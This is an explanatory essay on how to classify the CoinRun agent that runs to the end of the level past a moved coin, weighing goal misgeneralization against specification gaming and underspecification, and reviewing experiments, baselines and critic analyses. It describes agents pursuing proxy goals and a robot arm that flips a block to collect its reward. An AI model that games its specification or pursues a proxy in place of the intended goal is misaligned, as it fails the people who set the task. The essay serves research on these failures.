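# How to classify the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level instead of taking the coin

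## The game, its reward and the two labels in dispute

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers at OpenAI built in 2018 to test learning agents, programs that get better at a task by trial and error. The player's character runs and jumps through a level, shown from the side, towards a coin at the right-hand end. In experiments published in 2021 and 2022, other researchers trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin. The agent mostly ran past it to the right-hand end.

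*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented this result and three similar cases as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The behaviour can also be attributed to a fault in the training levels, and perhaps in how the designers specified the task. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so the reward did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. Which label fits depends on details of the game and on the exact meaning of each term.

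### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as a simplified relative of platform games such as Sonic the Hedgehog. The character starts at the far left of the level. The space between it and the coin contains stationary buzzsaws, pacing enemies, deadly chasms, and boxes the character can land on. An attempt ends when the character touches a hazard and dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.

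At each step, the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image centred on its character and chooses to move left or right, jump, step down, move diagonally, or do nothing. The image shows only part of the level, so near the start of a long level the coin is not yet in view, and heading right makes sense whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

A program generates each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The program picks one of three difficulty settings, then sets how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent can train for a very long time without repeating a level.

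OpenAI designed CoinRun to supply fresh levels, so that researchers could train agents on one set of levels and test them on another. Researchers at the time commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, and so could not tell skill from memory. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the OpenAI post that announced CoinRun, compares this to testing a program on the examples it was trained on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. They found substantial overfitting (good scores on familiar levels, worse ones on new levels) in agents trained on fewer than 4,000. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues later measured the same effect in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), a study of what a CoinRun network detects in the picture. In two separate runs, their agents trained on only 100 levels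 completed almost all of those levels but just 62% and 64% of unseen ones. With 100,000 training levels, agents in both runs completed more than 99% of unseen levels.

CoinRun's designers varied the levels a great deal but always put the coin at the end. They say the aim of the game is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", which specifies both the object and its location. Their experiments did not depend on separating the two, because the test levels came from the same generator and had the coin in the same place. A high score on new levels therefore showed that an agent could cross unfamiliar terrain, but not whether it was doing so to get the coin.

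The designers were measuring overfitting to particular levels, and keeping the coin in a constant place was a harmless simplification for that purpose. There is no sign that they meant it as a trap. They also built a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random and the agent has to search for them, sometimes retracing its steps. They could have scattered coins in CoinRun too, but they had no need to.

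The later experiments used a revised CoinRun from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that OpenAI published to test the same ability more broadly. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues list what the generator varies in this version. The list includes the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles, but not the coin's position. The revision made the game harder in one respect, because the picture no longer shows the character's speed in a corner.

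In the same work, the Procgen team trained a policy with its view of the game masked out, to find the score that an agent can reach trivially in CoinRun. It averaged 5 points out of a possible 10, which amounts to reaching the coin on about half the levels. A policy that sees nothing can do little but repeat some mixture of moves, presumably running right and jumping, so a crude habit of movement earned half the available reward even before anyone moved the coin. That figure doesn't measure how often a sighted agent that ignored the coin would bump into it by accident, because the blind policy couldn't see hazards either.

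CoinRun remains in use as a test bed. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, compares five learning agents on it.

### How an agent learns to play

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by rewarding what it does, without showing it the right moves. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and the game then updates and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In CoinRun the policy is a neural network that takes the game image as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely.

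The reward function is the rule, here written in code, that produces the number. In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, it is very short:

- touching the coin gives 10, and the level ends there;
- everything else gives 0.

The agent gets no points for making progress, surviving or reaching the wall at the right-hand end. Dying has no penalty beyond losing the chance to get the coin. Each attempt at a level therefore earns either 10 points or none.

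Discounting is a standard way to make later rewards count for less. The usual setting for CoinRun multiplies a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a coin reached after *T* steps is worth 10 × 0.999^*T* at the start of the level. That is about 9.5 for a coin reached after 50 steps and 6.1 after 500. An agent trained this way therefore has a reason to finish quickly.

The reward arrives only at the end of the level, perhaps hundreds of moves after the jump that made it possible. To handle this delay, the agents in these experiments use one network with two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and chooses the moves. The critic estimates from the current picture how much discounted reward is still to come. Since the coin is the only source of reward, this estimate amounts to the chance of completing the level, multiplied by the size of the reward and discounted for delay.

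Training works roughly as follows. The agent plays for a stretch while the critic estimates how well things will go. If things turn out better after a move than the critic estimated, the training method makes that move more likely in similar situations, and if they turn out worse, it makes the move less likely. The method also moves the critic's estimates towards what happened. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, this cycle repeats for 200 million steps over 100,000 generated levels. The method is called Proximal Policy Optimization because it limits how much the policy can change in each adjustment.

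After training, the actor alone determines the agent's moves. Those moves may not match the critic's value estimates, so evidence about the estimates does not necessarily show what the actor will do.

### The reward function and the training signal

A reward function written in code covers situations the agent never meets. Langosco and colleagues define it as a function *R* that assigns a number to every combination of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. If the coin is halfway along a level, the same rule gives 10 for touching it and 0 for running on to the end.

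The training signal consists only of the rewards that the agent could receive on its training levels, where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Suppose a different rule, *R*′, had replaced the reward code and gave 10 for reaching the right-hand end and 0 for everything else. On the training levels, *R*′ would have given the same rewards as the original code. The two rules differ only on a distinguishing level, meaning one where going for the coin and going for the end lead to different rewards, and the standard generator makes no such levels.

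One can therefore hold both that the reward was coded correctly and that it never gave the agent the information it needed to tell whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

### The terms

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue. In the experiments with the moved coin, that goal is to get the coin wherever it is. The researchers who moved the coin intended this. The makers of the original game had no reason to say whether they cared about the coin or the end of the level.

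A *proxy* is a target that is correlated with the intended goal in training but may not be later. Running to the right and reaching the end of the level are both proxies for getting the coin. While the coin stays at the right-hand end, an agent that pursues either proxy will do as well as one that pursues the coin.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the kinds of situation an agent met in training and the kinds it meets afterwards. New levels alone don't count, so there was no shift when OpenAI's researchers tested agents on unseen levels drawn at random by the same program. Moving the coin does cause a shift, because the training program could never have produced a level of that kind.

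Under such a shift, an agent may stop acting competently and run into buzzsaws or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. They use *goal misgeneralization* for the case where the agent still acts competently but earns little reward and appears to be pursuing something other than what its reward function rewards. They took the term from Rohin Shah, who had advised the project; an earlier version of their work used "objective robustness failure". "Goal" here refers to what the agent's behaviour looks aimed at, and does not imply that the network contains anything like a wish.

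*Specification gaming* is an older and better-known failure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm got the reward by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. The fault lay in the designers' choice of reward.

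By that test, CoinRun looks like the opposite case. An agent that games its specification scores well on the stated reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on it once the coin has moved. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures in this way. But Krakovna and her co-authors use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. If the training levels are part of the specification, then always putting the coin against the same wall might be a fault in it, even if the reward code is correct. It is less clear whether the agent gamed anything, since it earned its training score on levels where it did fetch the coin.

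A task is *underspecified* when the training data fit several different goals or policies equally well. Which one the agent learns then depends on the *inductive bias* of the network and its training method, meaning their tendency to arrive at some of the fitting solutions sooner than others. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that the link between situations and reward is underspecified in their CoinRun levels. Both sides therefore agree that underspecification is present, but people can dispute whether it is a cause of goal misgeneralization or a reason to withhold that label.

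Writers on AI safety have an older pair of terms for much the same distinction. They call a fault in the objective *outer misalignment*, and a fault in what the agent learned from a sound objective *inner misalignment*. These terms are awkward to apply to CoinRun because the reward function as written differs from the training signal the agent received, so anyone using them has to decide which of the two is "the objective".

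The failure could be classified in three ways. The agent may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The designers may have specified the task badly, if the specification includes the levels. Or the training data may have left the goal open, in which case the "wrong" goal was a guess that the agent could not check. These explanations may be compatible, depending on what the agent did, what it had learned to pursue, and how strictly one reads the word "correct".

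## What the agent did when the coin was moved

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a June post on the forum LessWrong, described the CoinRun agent and three similar cases. The team had already released a preprint by then, and Langosco and colleagues presented the work in 2022 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The description of one measurement changed between the post and the later paper, and that affects how far one can trust the numbers.

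### The experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on the game's hard setting for 200 million steps, using 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. That averages 2,000 steps per level, enough for several attempts at each. With so many levels, memorised routes are unlikely to explain anything the agent did later.

The network had no memory and picked each move from a single picture, so once a coin had passed out of view, the agent could not detect that it had run past one.

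For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The agent did no training on these levels. It still crossed the terrain competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Sometimes it ran or jumped into the coin by accident and collected the reward. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the network's starting values.

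Reaching the wall doesn't end an attempt, so an agent that arrives early has hundreds of steps left to go back for the coin.

To check that the behaviour was not peculiar to their own network, jbkjr and Langosco also ran the CoinRun agent from *Understanding RL Vision*, by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, on the moved-coin levels. It too ran on to the end unless it bumped into the coin, though they described this behaviour without giving a rate. Jacob Hilton commented under the post that his team had trained the agent on the original CoinRun, whereas the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed display in the corner of the picture. The agent therefore still ran competently to the end with both the coin moved and the speed display missing. Hilton had no doubt that "trying to get to the end of the level" was the best description of what it did.

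### Two kinds of failure

An agent can miss the coin because it plays badly or because it is heading for something else, and Langosco and colleagues counted these outcomes separately. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a goal failure, the agent reaches the end without the coin.

According to the 2022 paper, the team measured the rate of capability failure on the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and the rate of goal failure on test levels with a randomly placed coin. The 2021 post gives the impression that both rates came from moved-coin levels, because jbkjr and Langosco write that they ran the agents on those levels and then present both rates as the result. Either the team changed the measurement or the paper corrected the post's description.

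If the later account is right, the two rates can't be added together. On a moved-coin level, every attempt ends with the agent getting the coin, reaching the wall without it, or dying or getting stuck. The published rates give the share for only one of these outcomes, so we can't tell from them how often the agent collected the coin or how often it died on the new levels.

The count of goal failures also understates how often the agent ignored the coin. An attempt did not count as a goal failure if the agent ran past the coin but died on a buzzsaw before reaching the end, and it counted as a success if the agent ran into the coin by chance. An agent that always ignored the coin could therefore still have a modest rate of goal failure.

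*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later study of other games, handled this more thoroughly. It treats low reward on distinguishing levels as a sign of goal misgeneralization, and checks that incompetence isn't the cause. It scores each policy on ordinary levels and also measures how much proxy reward the policy earns, which was not used in training. A policy that does well on both is pursuing the proxy. The equivalent for CoinRun would be to report how often the agent reached the wall, got the coin or died on one set of moved-coin levels.

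### Adding a few moved coins to training

Langosco and colleagues then tested how easily the behaviour could be changed. They trained a series of agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin at a random place and the rest with it at the end. They plotted the two failure rates against the share of randomised levels, from 0 to 20%. Because these agents had seen moved coins in training, this was the team's only experiment that did not test agents solely on unfamiliar kinds of level.

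When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents were much better at going for it in the test, and larger shares helped further. The researchers present the rates as a graph. A commenter, adamShimi, estimated from the version in the 2021 post that randomizing 2% of levels cut goal failures to about a third of their former rate, which fits the researchers' description of a great improvement.

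On some of the roughly 2,000 levels (2% of 100,000) where the coin was placed at random, it would still have been close to the wall at the end or on the route the agent would take anyway. So running past the coin probably lost the agent its reward on fewer than 2% of levels. The same result can support either side of the dispute about what caused the original behaviour.

In the graph, adamShimi also noticed that failures of capability became more frequent as the share of random coins rose. He guessed that an agent trained with a few random coins learns that running right isn't enough before it becomes competent at anything more complicated. This would mean the extra variety made the agents somewhat worse players. But if the 2022 description of the measurement is correct, each agent's capability was measured on levels like those it had trained on. Agents trained with more random coins would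 then have been tested on more levels where the coin was somewhere awkward, so they may have failed more often only because their tests were harder.

### DeepMind's replication

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind repeated the experiment using V-MPO, another method that learns from the agent's own play, instead of Proximal Policy Optimization. Their network included an LSTM, which gave the agent some memory of what it had already seen. They drew their training levels from the first 100 million or so that the generator can produce, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, and tested on later ones.

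They also controlled the coin's position more finely, setting its horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length and dropping it from there until it landed on something solid. For each agent, they chose where the range of positions began and drew positions at random between that point and the end of the level, in steps of 10%. They varied the range independently in training and testing to see how an agent trained on one range performed on the others.

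Each result is an average over ten random seeds. For each seed, the team kept the version of the network that earned the highest average reward in periodic checks during training, and ran it for 1,000 attempts. They reported the average reward out of 10, so a 6 would mean the agent got the coin 60% of the time. This score doesn't distinguish deaths from missed coins, as Langosco and colleagues tried to do. Shah and colleagues relied on the agent's visible behaviour to tell them apart.

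The main result held in the replication. An agent trained with the coin always at the end still reached the end on new levels, typically ignored a coin in the middle, and scored poorly. The replication was not entirely independent, because Rohin Shah had advised the original team. But the learning method, network, levels and way of placing the coin all differed, so a quirk of one team's setup is unlikely to have produced the same behaviour in both.

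DeepMind's agent had the means to remember the coin and still went to the end of the level, so the first agent's failure to go back probably wasn't just a matter of forgetting a coin it could no longer see. A lack of memory also wouldn't explain why an agent passed a coin that was in view, since taking that coin requires no memory.

Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough to make agents go for the coin wherever it was, even when it was much nearer the start than it had ever been in training.

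DeepMind drew coin positions in steps of 10%, so a range starting at 80% put the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level. If each position was equally likely, about two-thirds of the training levels had the coin slightly short of the end. Langosco and colleagues instead put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels. Both changes worked, and neither required changing the reward code.

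### Later studies

Researchers seem to have since moved on to wider questions instead of rerunning the moved-coin test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments unlike those it trained in. It aims to predict an agent's behaviour in a new setting from how the agent was trained, and it treats the kind of result seen in CoinRun as one possible outcome among others.

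*Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* studied another case from the 2022 paper, a maze in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line must later choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The study trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze. Changing only the random seed in training could change the agents' preferences, and some seeds produced outliers.

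This is a reason to be wary of any claim about CoinRun based on one trained network. The two main experiments used ten seeds each, and Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across their seeds. An average such as DeepMind's could still hide an unusual run among the ten.

### Whether the agent noticed the coin

An agent that doesn't respond to coins will still collect some, because the levels mostly run from left to right and a randomly placed coin often lies on the route. Finding out whether the trained agent was at least partly going for the coin requires knowing how many coins it would have hit by accident. Three groups tried to measure this in different ways.

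DeepMind's test is the easiest to interpret. Shah and colleagues ran their agent, which they had trained with the coin at the end of the level, on levels where the coin was present but invisible. It earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible. Because the same agent was tested in both conditions, any steady attraction to the coin should have raised its reward when the coin was visible. Shah and colleagues concluded that the agent was hitting the coin at random on its way to the end. The test would miss an attraction that helped on some levels and hurt on others, for example by drawing the agent towards a coin beside a hazard.

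At first sight, Langosco and colleagues' baseline points the other way. It represents an agent that ignores the coin completely, and they observe that the rate of goal misgeneralization was lower than this baseline even when the coin was always at the end in training. Taken at face value, that means the agent did a little better than one that couldn't see the coin.

However, it is unclear whether the baseline in the graph is a rate of success or failure. The body of the paper describes it as how often an invisible coin "would be captured", which is a rate of success. But the graph plots it on an axis for frequency of failure, and the version in the ICML proceedings labels it "fully objective nonrobust", an older term for an agent that completely misgeneralizes. Read this way, the line shows how often an agent that cannot see the coin fails.

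If the line were a capture rate, the graph would compare how often the trained agent misses the coin with how often a blind one hits it, and the first number could easily be smaller even if the trained agent never noticed the coin. Reading the line as a failure rate makes more sense of the graph, but the two rates may then count different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent blind to the coin plays 100 levels. It bumps into the coin on 55, dies or gets stuck on 10, and reaches the end without the coin on 35. By the paper's definition, its rate of goal failure is 35%. If the baseline counts every level on which the invisible coin went uncollected, it is 45%. The blind agent would then score ten points better than the baseline for blind agents, only because the baseline includes the levels where the agent died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues don't describe their calculation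 in enough detail to rule this out, so the gap between the trained agent and the baseline is weak evidence that the agent noticed the coin.

The third measure comes from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent with the same recipe, using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin on 59.13% of them. A policy that had learned nothing, and switched at random between moving right, jumping to the right and moving down to the right, got it on 55.50%.

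In this test, the trained agent missed the coin on about two in five levels. Saying that it "ignores" the coin describes how it plays and doesn't mean its success rate is near zero. The crude policy's score is high partly because moving the coin makes many levels easier. To reach a coin a third of the way along, the character only has to survive the first third of the obstacles.

The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance differences in the levels played. If both policies played 50,000 levels, such differences would account for a few tenths of a point. But the trained agent can dodge monsters and avoid lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that this explains the whole gap. The comparison can't settle whether it does, because the policies differ in both skill and possible interest in the coin. DeepMind's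 test avoids this problem by comparing an agent with itself. Armstrong and colleagues also describe training only one standard agent, so we can't tell how much the 59.13% would vary with the seed.

They add that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper's graph. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the original team had used a different baseline, and considered the new scoring method reasonable. The two sets of figures therefore can't be compared directly, and it is still unclear how the original baseline worked.

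Armstrong and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that the agent was trying to get the coin. On one level, it stood against the right-hand wall and kept jumping up and down while the coin was visible on the screen behind it. This behavior can be interpreted without a baseline, because the agent had nothing left to do on the right and still did not turn back.

The same study also tested an agent trained further to go for the coin, using a method from the company Aligned AI and a single hint from a person about which goal was right. It got the coin on 71.70% of levels. Two of the study's authors work for Aligned AI, so an independent check of that figure would be welcome. If an agent that was trying to get the coin missed it on more than a quarter of levels, then some of the standard agent's 40.87% miss rate was probably due to difficult terrain rather than its goal.

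All three measures are compatible with an agent that collects the great majority of its coins by running into them by chance on its way to the end of the level. They don't rule out a small response to the coin, but it would add at most a few points in Armstrong and colleagues' test and would be too small to stand out in DeepMind's averages. jbkjr and Langosco thought it plausible that the critic, at least, responded to the coin, although the actor ran past it.

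## What the agent learned to pursue: the end of the level, the wall or simply the right

When the coin is moved, the trained agent runs right, gets past the obstacles and ends up against the tall wall at the end of the level. Several goals could produce this behavior. The agent may be heading for the end of the level or for the wall itself, or it may just keep moving right until something stops it. In each case, it could also be weakly drawn to the coin. These goals would lead to different behavior only on stranger levels, such as one where the character can walk through the wall or one where the coin lies off the agent's route.

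| Description of the target | Coin moved, wall solid | Wall the agent can pass through | Coin a short way off the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the level | Runs to the wall | Unclear, because the level no longer has an obvious end | Runs past |
| The wall | Runs to the wall | Stops there or comes back | Runs past |
| Movement to the right | Runs to the wall | Runs on | Runs past |
| Movement to the right, with a weak pull to the coin | Runs to the wall, with a few extra coins | Runs on | Sometimes turns aside |

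The team that ran the original experiment changed its description between 2021 and 2022. In their forum post, jbkjr and Langosco wrote that the agent had learned something like "get to the end of the level". They mentioned moving right mainly to explain this, guessing that the network favoured going to the end because it takes such a simple pattern of moves. In the accompanying preprint, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) classed the CoinRun target as an "action space proxy", meaning one that can be stated in terms of the agent's own moves, without mentioning anything in the picture. They still described the agent as having learned to reach the far right end.

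By 2022 Langosco and colleagues had run further tests and concluded that the agent's policy was to "move right", which they distinguished from moving to the wall. Other writers have mostly kept the older wording. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as reaching the end of the level, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives it as "go to the end of the level". The difference matters for working out which feature of the training levels the network had learned to use, but hardly matters for showing that the agent missed the coin.

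### What raised the critic's estimate

Two of the 2022 tests concerned the critic, the output that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, including the end, where it had been in every training level.

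An accurate critic would have responded to a coin in the middle of a level, since an agent about to reach it is about to get the reward. The critic's forecast was therefore wrong on these levels, whatever the agent was trying to do. But the test can't exclude a small effect. If 950 is the total number of images, each combination of stage and coin had only a fraction of them, and an average could also hide a response that appears only when the coin is very close.

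The researchers also drew attribution maps, which show how much a very slight change in each pixel would change the critic's estimate (the gradient of the estimate with respect to that pixel). They then divided each map by its largest value and blurred it. On both ordinary and moved-coin levels, the maps gave a lot of weight to the end wall and occasionally some to the coin, enemies and buzzsaws.

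The direction of these effects was hard to interpret. A buzzsaw should lower the estimate, but on some maps it seemed to raise it, so Langosco and colleagues considered only the size of each effect. They concluded from the maps that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps are weaker evidence than the 950 images because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to pixels, and removing a coin from an image is a large change.

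### The wall that let the agent through

To see whether the agent's moves followed the critic's estimates, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical attempt, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, about where the coin stood in training. The agent then ran on into places that the critic rated lower. If it had followed those estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

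Langosco and colleagues call the actor's target a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic's value estimate tracked the wall, a proxy for the coin, and the actor moved right, a proxy for getting to the wall.

The result is strong evidence that the agent was not trying to be at the wall. It is less clear evidence against "the end of the level". Once the wall is no longer a barrier, the furthest point to the right lies beyond it, so an agent trying to get as far right as possible would also run past the wall. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the coin and wall on the left, would test "move right" more directly, but the team did not report one. The 114 arrivals may also all come from a single trained network.

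The actor might not stop at the wall because training gave it little reason to stay there. During training, the agent reached the coin at about the same moment as the wall, and touching the coin ended the attempt, so it had almost no practice at standing by the wall with nothing to collect.

"Move right" is also too simple because the agent jumps over chasms and avoids enemies, and sometimes avoiding enemies takes priority over moving right. On one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, their standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, although the coin was within reach. An agent they had retrained to go for the coin jumped straight to it, completing the level before the monsters got close. "Move right where it is safe to" describes the standard agent better.

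### Why the actor and the critic can part

In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and the critic share the part of the network that processes the image, but each has its own final layers. Training adjusts the critic to predict the reward accurately and the actor to favour moves that turn out better than the critic predicted.

The measure of "better" is called the advantage. In its simplest form, it is the reward for a move, plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next picture, minus its estimate for the current one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step to the right earns no reward but raises the critic's estimate from 7.0 to 7.2. The advantage is 0.999 × 7.2 − 7.0, or about 0.19, so training makes that step more likely.

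The actor only needs to find moves that tend to have a positive advantage, and on levels that run from left to right, moving right is usually one of them. It doesn't need to reproduce the 7.0 or the 7.2, or to detect whatever made the critic's estimate rise. The critic needs more information because its estimate depends on how far away the reward is, and a visible wall is a reliable sign that the reward is close.

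This account of the split is an inference from how the training method works. Langosco and colleagues say only that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, but later work on the same training method supports the idea that the two outputs need different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained on the Procgen games, some with an actor and critic that share their image processing and others in which each has its own.

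When the researchers separated the actor from the critic, the critic's part carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was on, and the actor's part carried 20% less. Information about whether two pictures were consecutive rose 324% in the critic's part and fell 96% in the actor's. Information about which move the agent had made between two pictures rose 23% in the actor's part and fell 48% in the critic's.

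Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It only needs to know whether the current part is defective to choose correctly, but it would also need to know how many parts are left to estimate its future reward. They argue that one shared network generally can't be ideal for both purposes. Their measurements don't directly describe the CoinRun agents, because the actor and critic in those agents shared most of their network. Sharing may limit how far the actor and critic can diverge, but it didn't prevent them from diverging at the permeable wall.

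The critic affects the agent's moves only through training. The network was fixed during the test, so the drop in the critic's estimate beyond the permeable wall had no effect on what the agent did. If the agent had still been learning, the drop would have given the step through the wall a negative advantage, and training would have made that step less likely, at least at first.

Anyone making a claim about "the agent's goal" should therefore specify whether it is based on the actor or the critic. Koch and colleagues base theirs on behaviour, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. By this standard, the agent's goal is whatever the actor pursues, although some people would dispute that running right is a goal at all. The critic's estimates forecast reward and show which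 features of the picture the network treats as signs of it.

Langosco and colleagues also conclude from the split that an agent could pursue the wrong target even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. Someone who examined only the critic would then find nothing wrong.

### The coin in *Understanding RL Vision*

An earlier study seems to conflict with the finding that the critic ignores the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues examined a network they had trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about two billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. In one of its middle layers they found features (combinations of the layer's signals) that respond to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the critic's estimate of the chance of success. The coin feature usually raised the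 estimate, and enemies usually lowered it. At one point the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

Hilton and his colleagues also cautioned that, because a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. Suppose the estimate ought to rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. A positive contribution from the coin on ordinary levels therefore doesn't show how the critic would respond to a coin with no wall beside it.

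jbkjr and Langosco tried to find out by using the same tools on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the critic's estimate. They also repeated the search for features, using pictures from the moved-coin levels. On ordinary levels one feature had clearly picked out coins. On the new levels coins turned up in several features, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none of the features seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They thought it clearer to follow the critic's estimate through one whole attempt, in which it rose far more as the agent approached the wall than it did for the coin.

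Jacob Hilton, the study's main contributor, raised several objections to this re-analysis in a comment under the post. One was that the moved-coin levels lacked the speed display his network had trained with, which made them more different from its training levels than the researchers may have realised. The missing display could have affected the coin feature in particular, which, according to *Understanding RL Vision*, also responded strongly to the display when the agent moved right at full speed. Hilton noted that his team had published networks for the versions with and without the display, so anyone could check how much it mattered.

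Hilton also objected that the researchers used moved-coin levels both to select the most important features and to measure each one's contribution. The original coin feature might still have contributed something on those levels, but too little to be selected. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the moved-coin ones.

He added that if the coin feature did contribute less, there were two possible reasons. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place and so partly fail to detect it, or they might detect it but the later layers might give it little weight in the estimate. He thought both were probably involved.

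Hilton's last point was that the apparent presence of coins in several features may not mean much. The pictures used to illustrate each feature are the examples that produce the strongest response, so coins may appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

These objections weaken the re-analysis of Hilton's network, but not the later test with 950 images. Langosco and colleagues ran that test on an agent trained on the Procgen version and didn't have to select any features. It also covered far more than the single attempt shown in the post. Both studies may be right about their own networks, which differed in design, length of training and game version. One critic may have learned to respond to the coin as well as the wall, while the other relied on the wall.

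Finding no clean coin feature also doesn't prove that a network can't detect coins. Hilton and his colleagues edited their network to blind it to the buzzsaw feature, and the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had another way of detecting them. Making the same edit for coins would have shown whether the coin feature affected the agent's behaviour as well as the critic's estimate, but they didn't do this.

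### Would the agent make a detour for the coin?

Much of this evidence is about the critic. The actor could still have a weak tendency to go for the coin, which would be hard to notice when the coin lies on the way to the end. A more sensitive test would put the coin in view but off the agent's route, for example on a ledge that takes a few extra jumps to reach, and vary the length of the detour. An agent with a weak tendency to go for the coin might take short detours but not long ones. An agent without that tendency would reach the coin only by accident, and the researchers would need to run the same levels with an invisible coin to measure how often that happens.

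The coin would have to stay on the screen, because the agent of Langosco and colleagues had no memory. It should also lie ahead of the character, which is always in the centre of the picture. *Understanding RL Vision* reports that coins never appeared in the left half of the picture on ordinary levels, so an agent may fail to turn back for a coin because it has never seen one there.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of this kind on CoinRun. The closest is an example from Armstrong and colleagues, whose standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall although the coin was visible behind it. Their retrained agent went back for the coin in the same situation, so turning back was possible. But this was one level, the coin was on the unfamiliar side of the picture, and the retrained agent had trained for 100,000 extra steps on levels with moved coins, where it could have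 learned to turn back.

Armstrong and colleagues also made an agent using the average of a reward for getting to the right and a reward for getting the coin. It collected the coin on 65.42% of levels, almost exactly midway between the standard agent and the one retrained on the coin alone. A much weaker interest in the coin might not visibly change the success rate, so a detour test would be useful.

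Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show how researchers could measure such an interest. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then tested them in mazes containing two objects. For each pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first, if either, in each of 100 attempts. They gave every object a score *s*, chosen so that the probability of the agent preferring object A to object B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

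Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. They were right about 90% of the time, which would not be possible if the agent's choices were erratic. The agents' preferences were a matter of degree, and an object's shape usually influenced them more than its colour. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand end could replace the two objects, with the distance to each varying from level to level.

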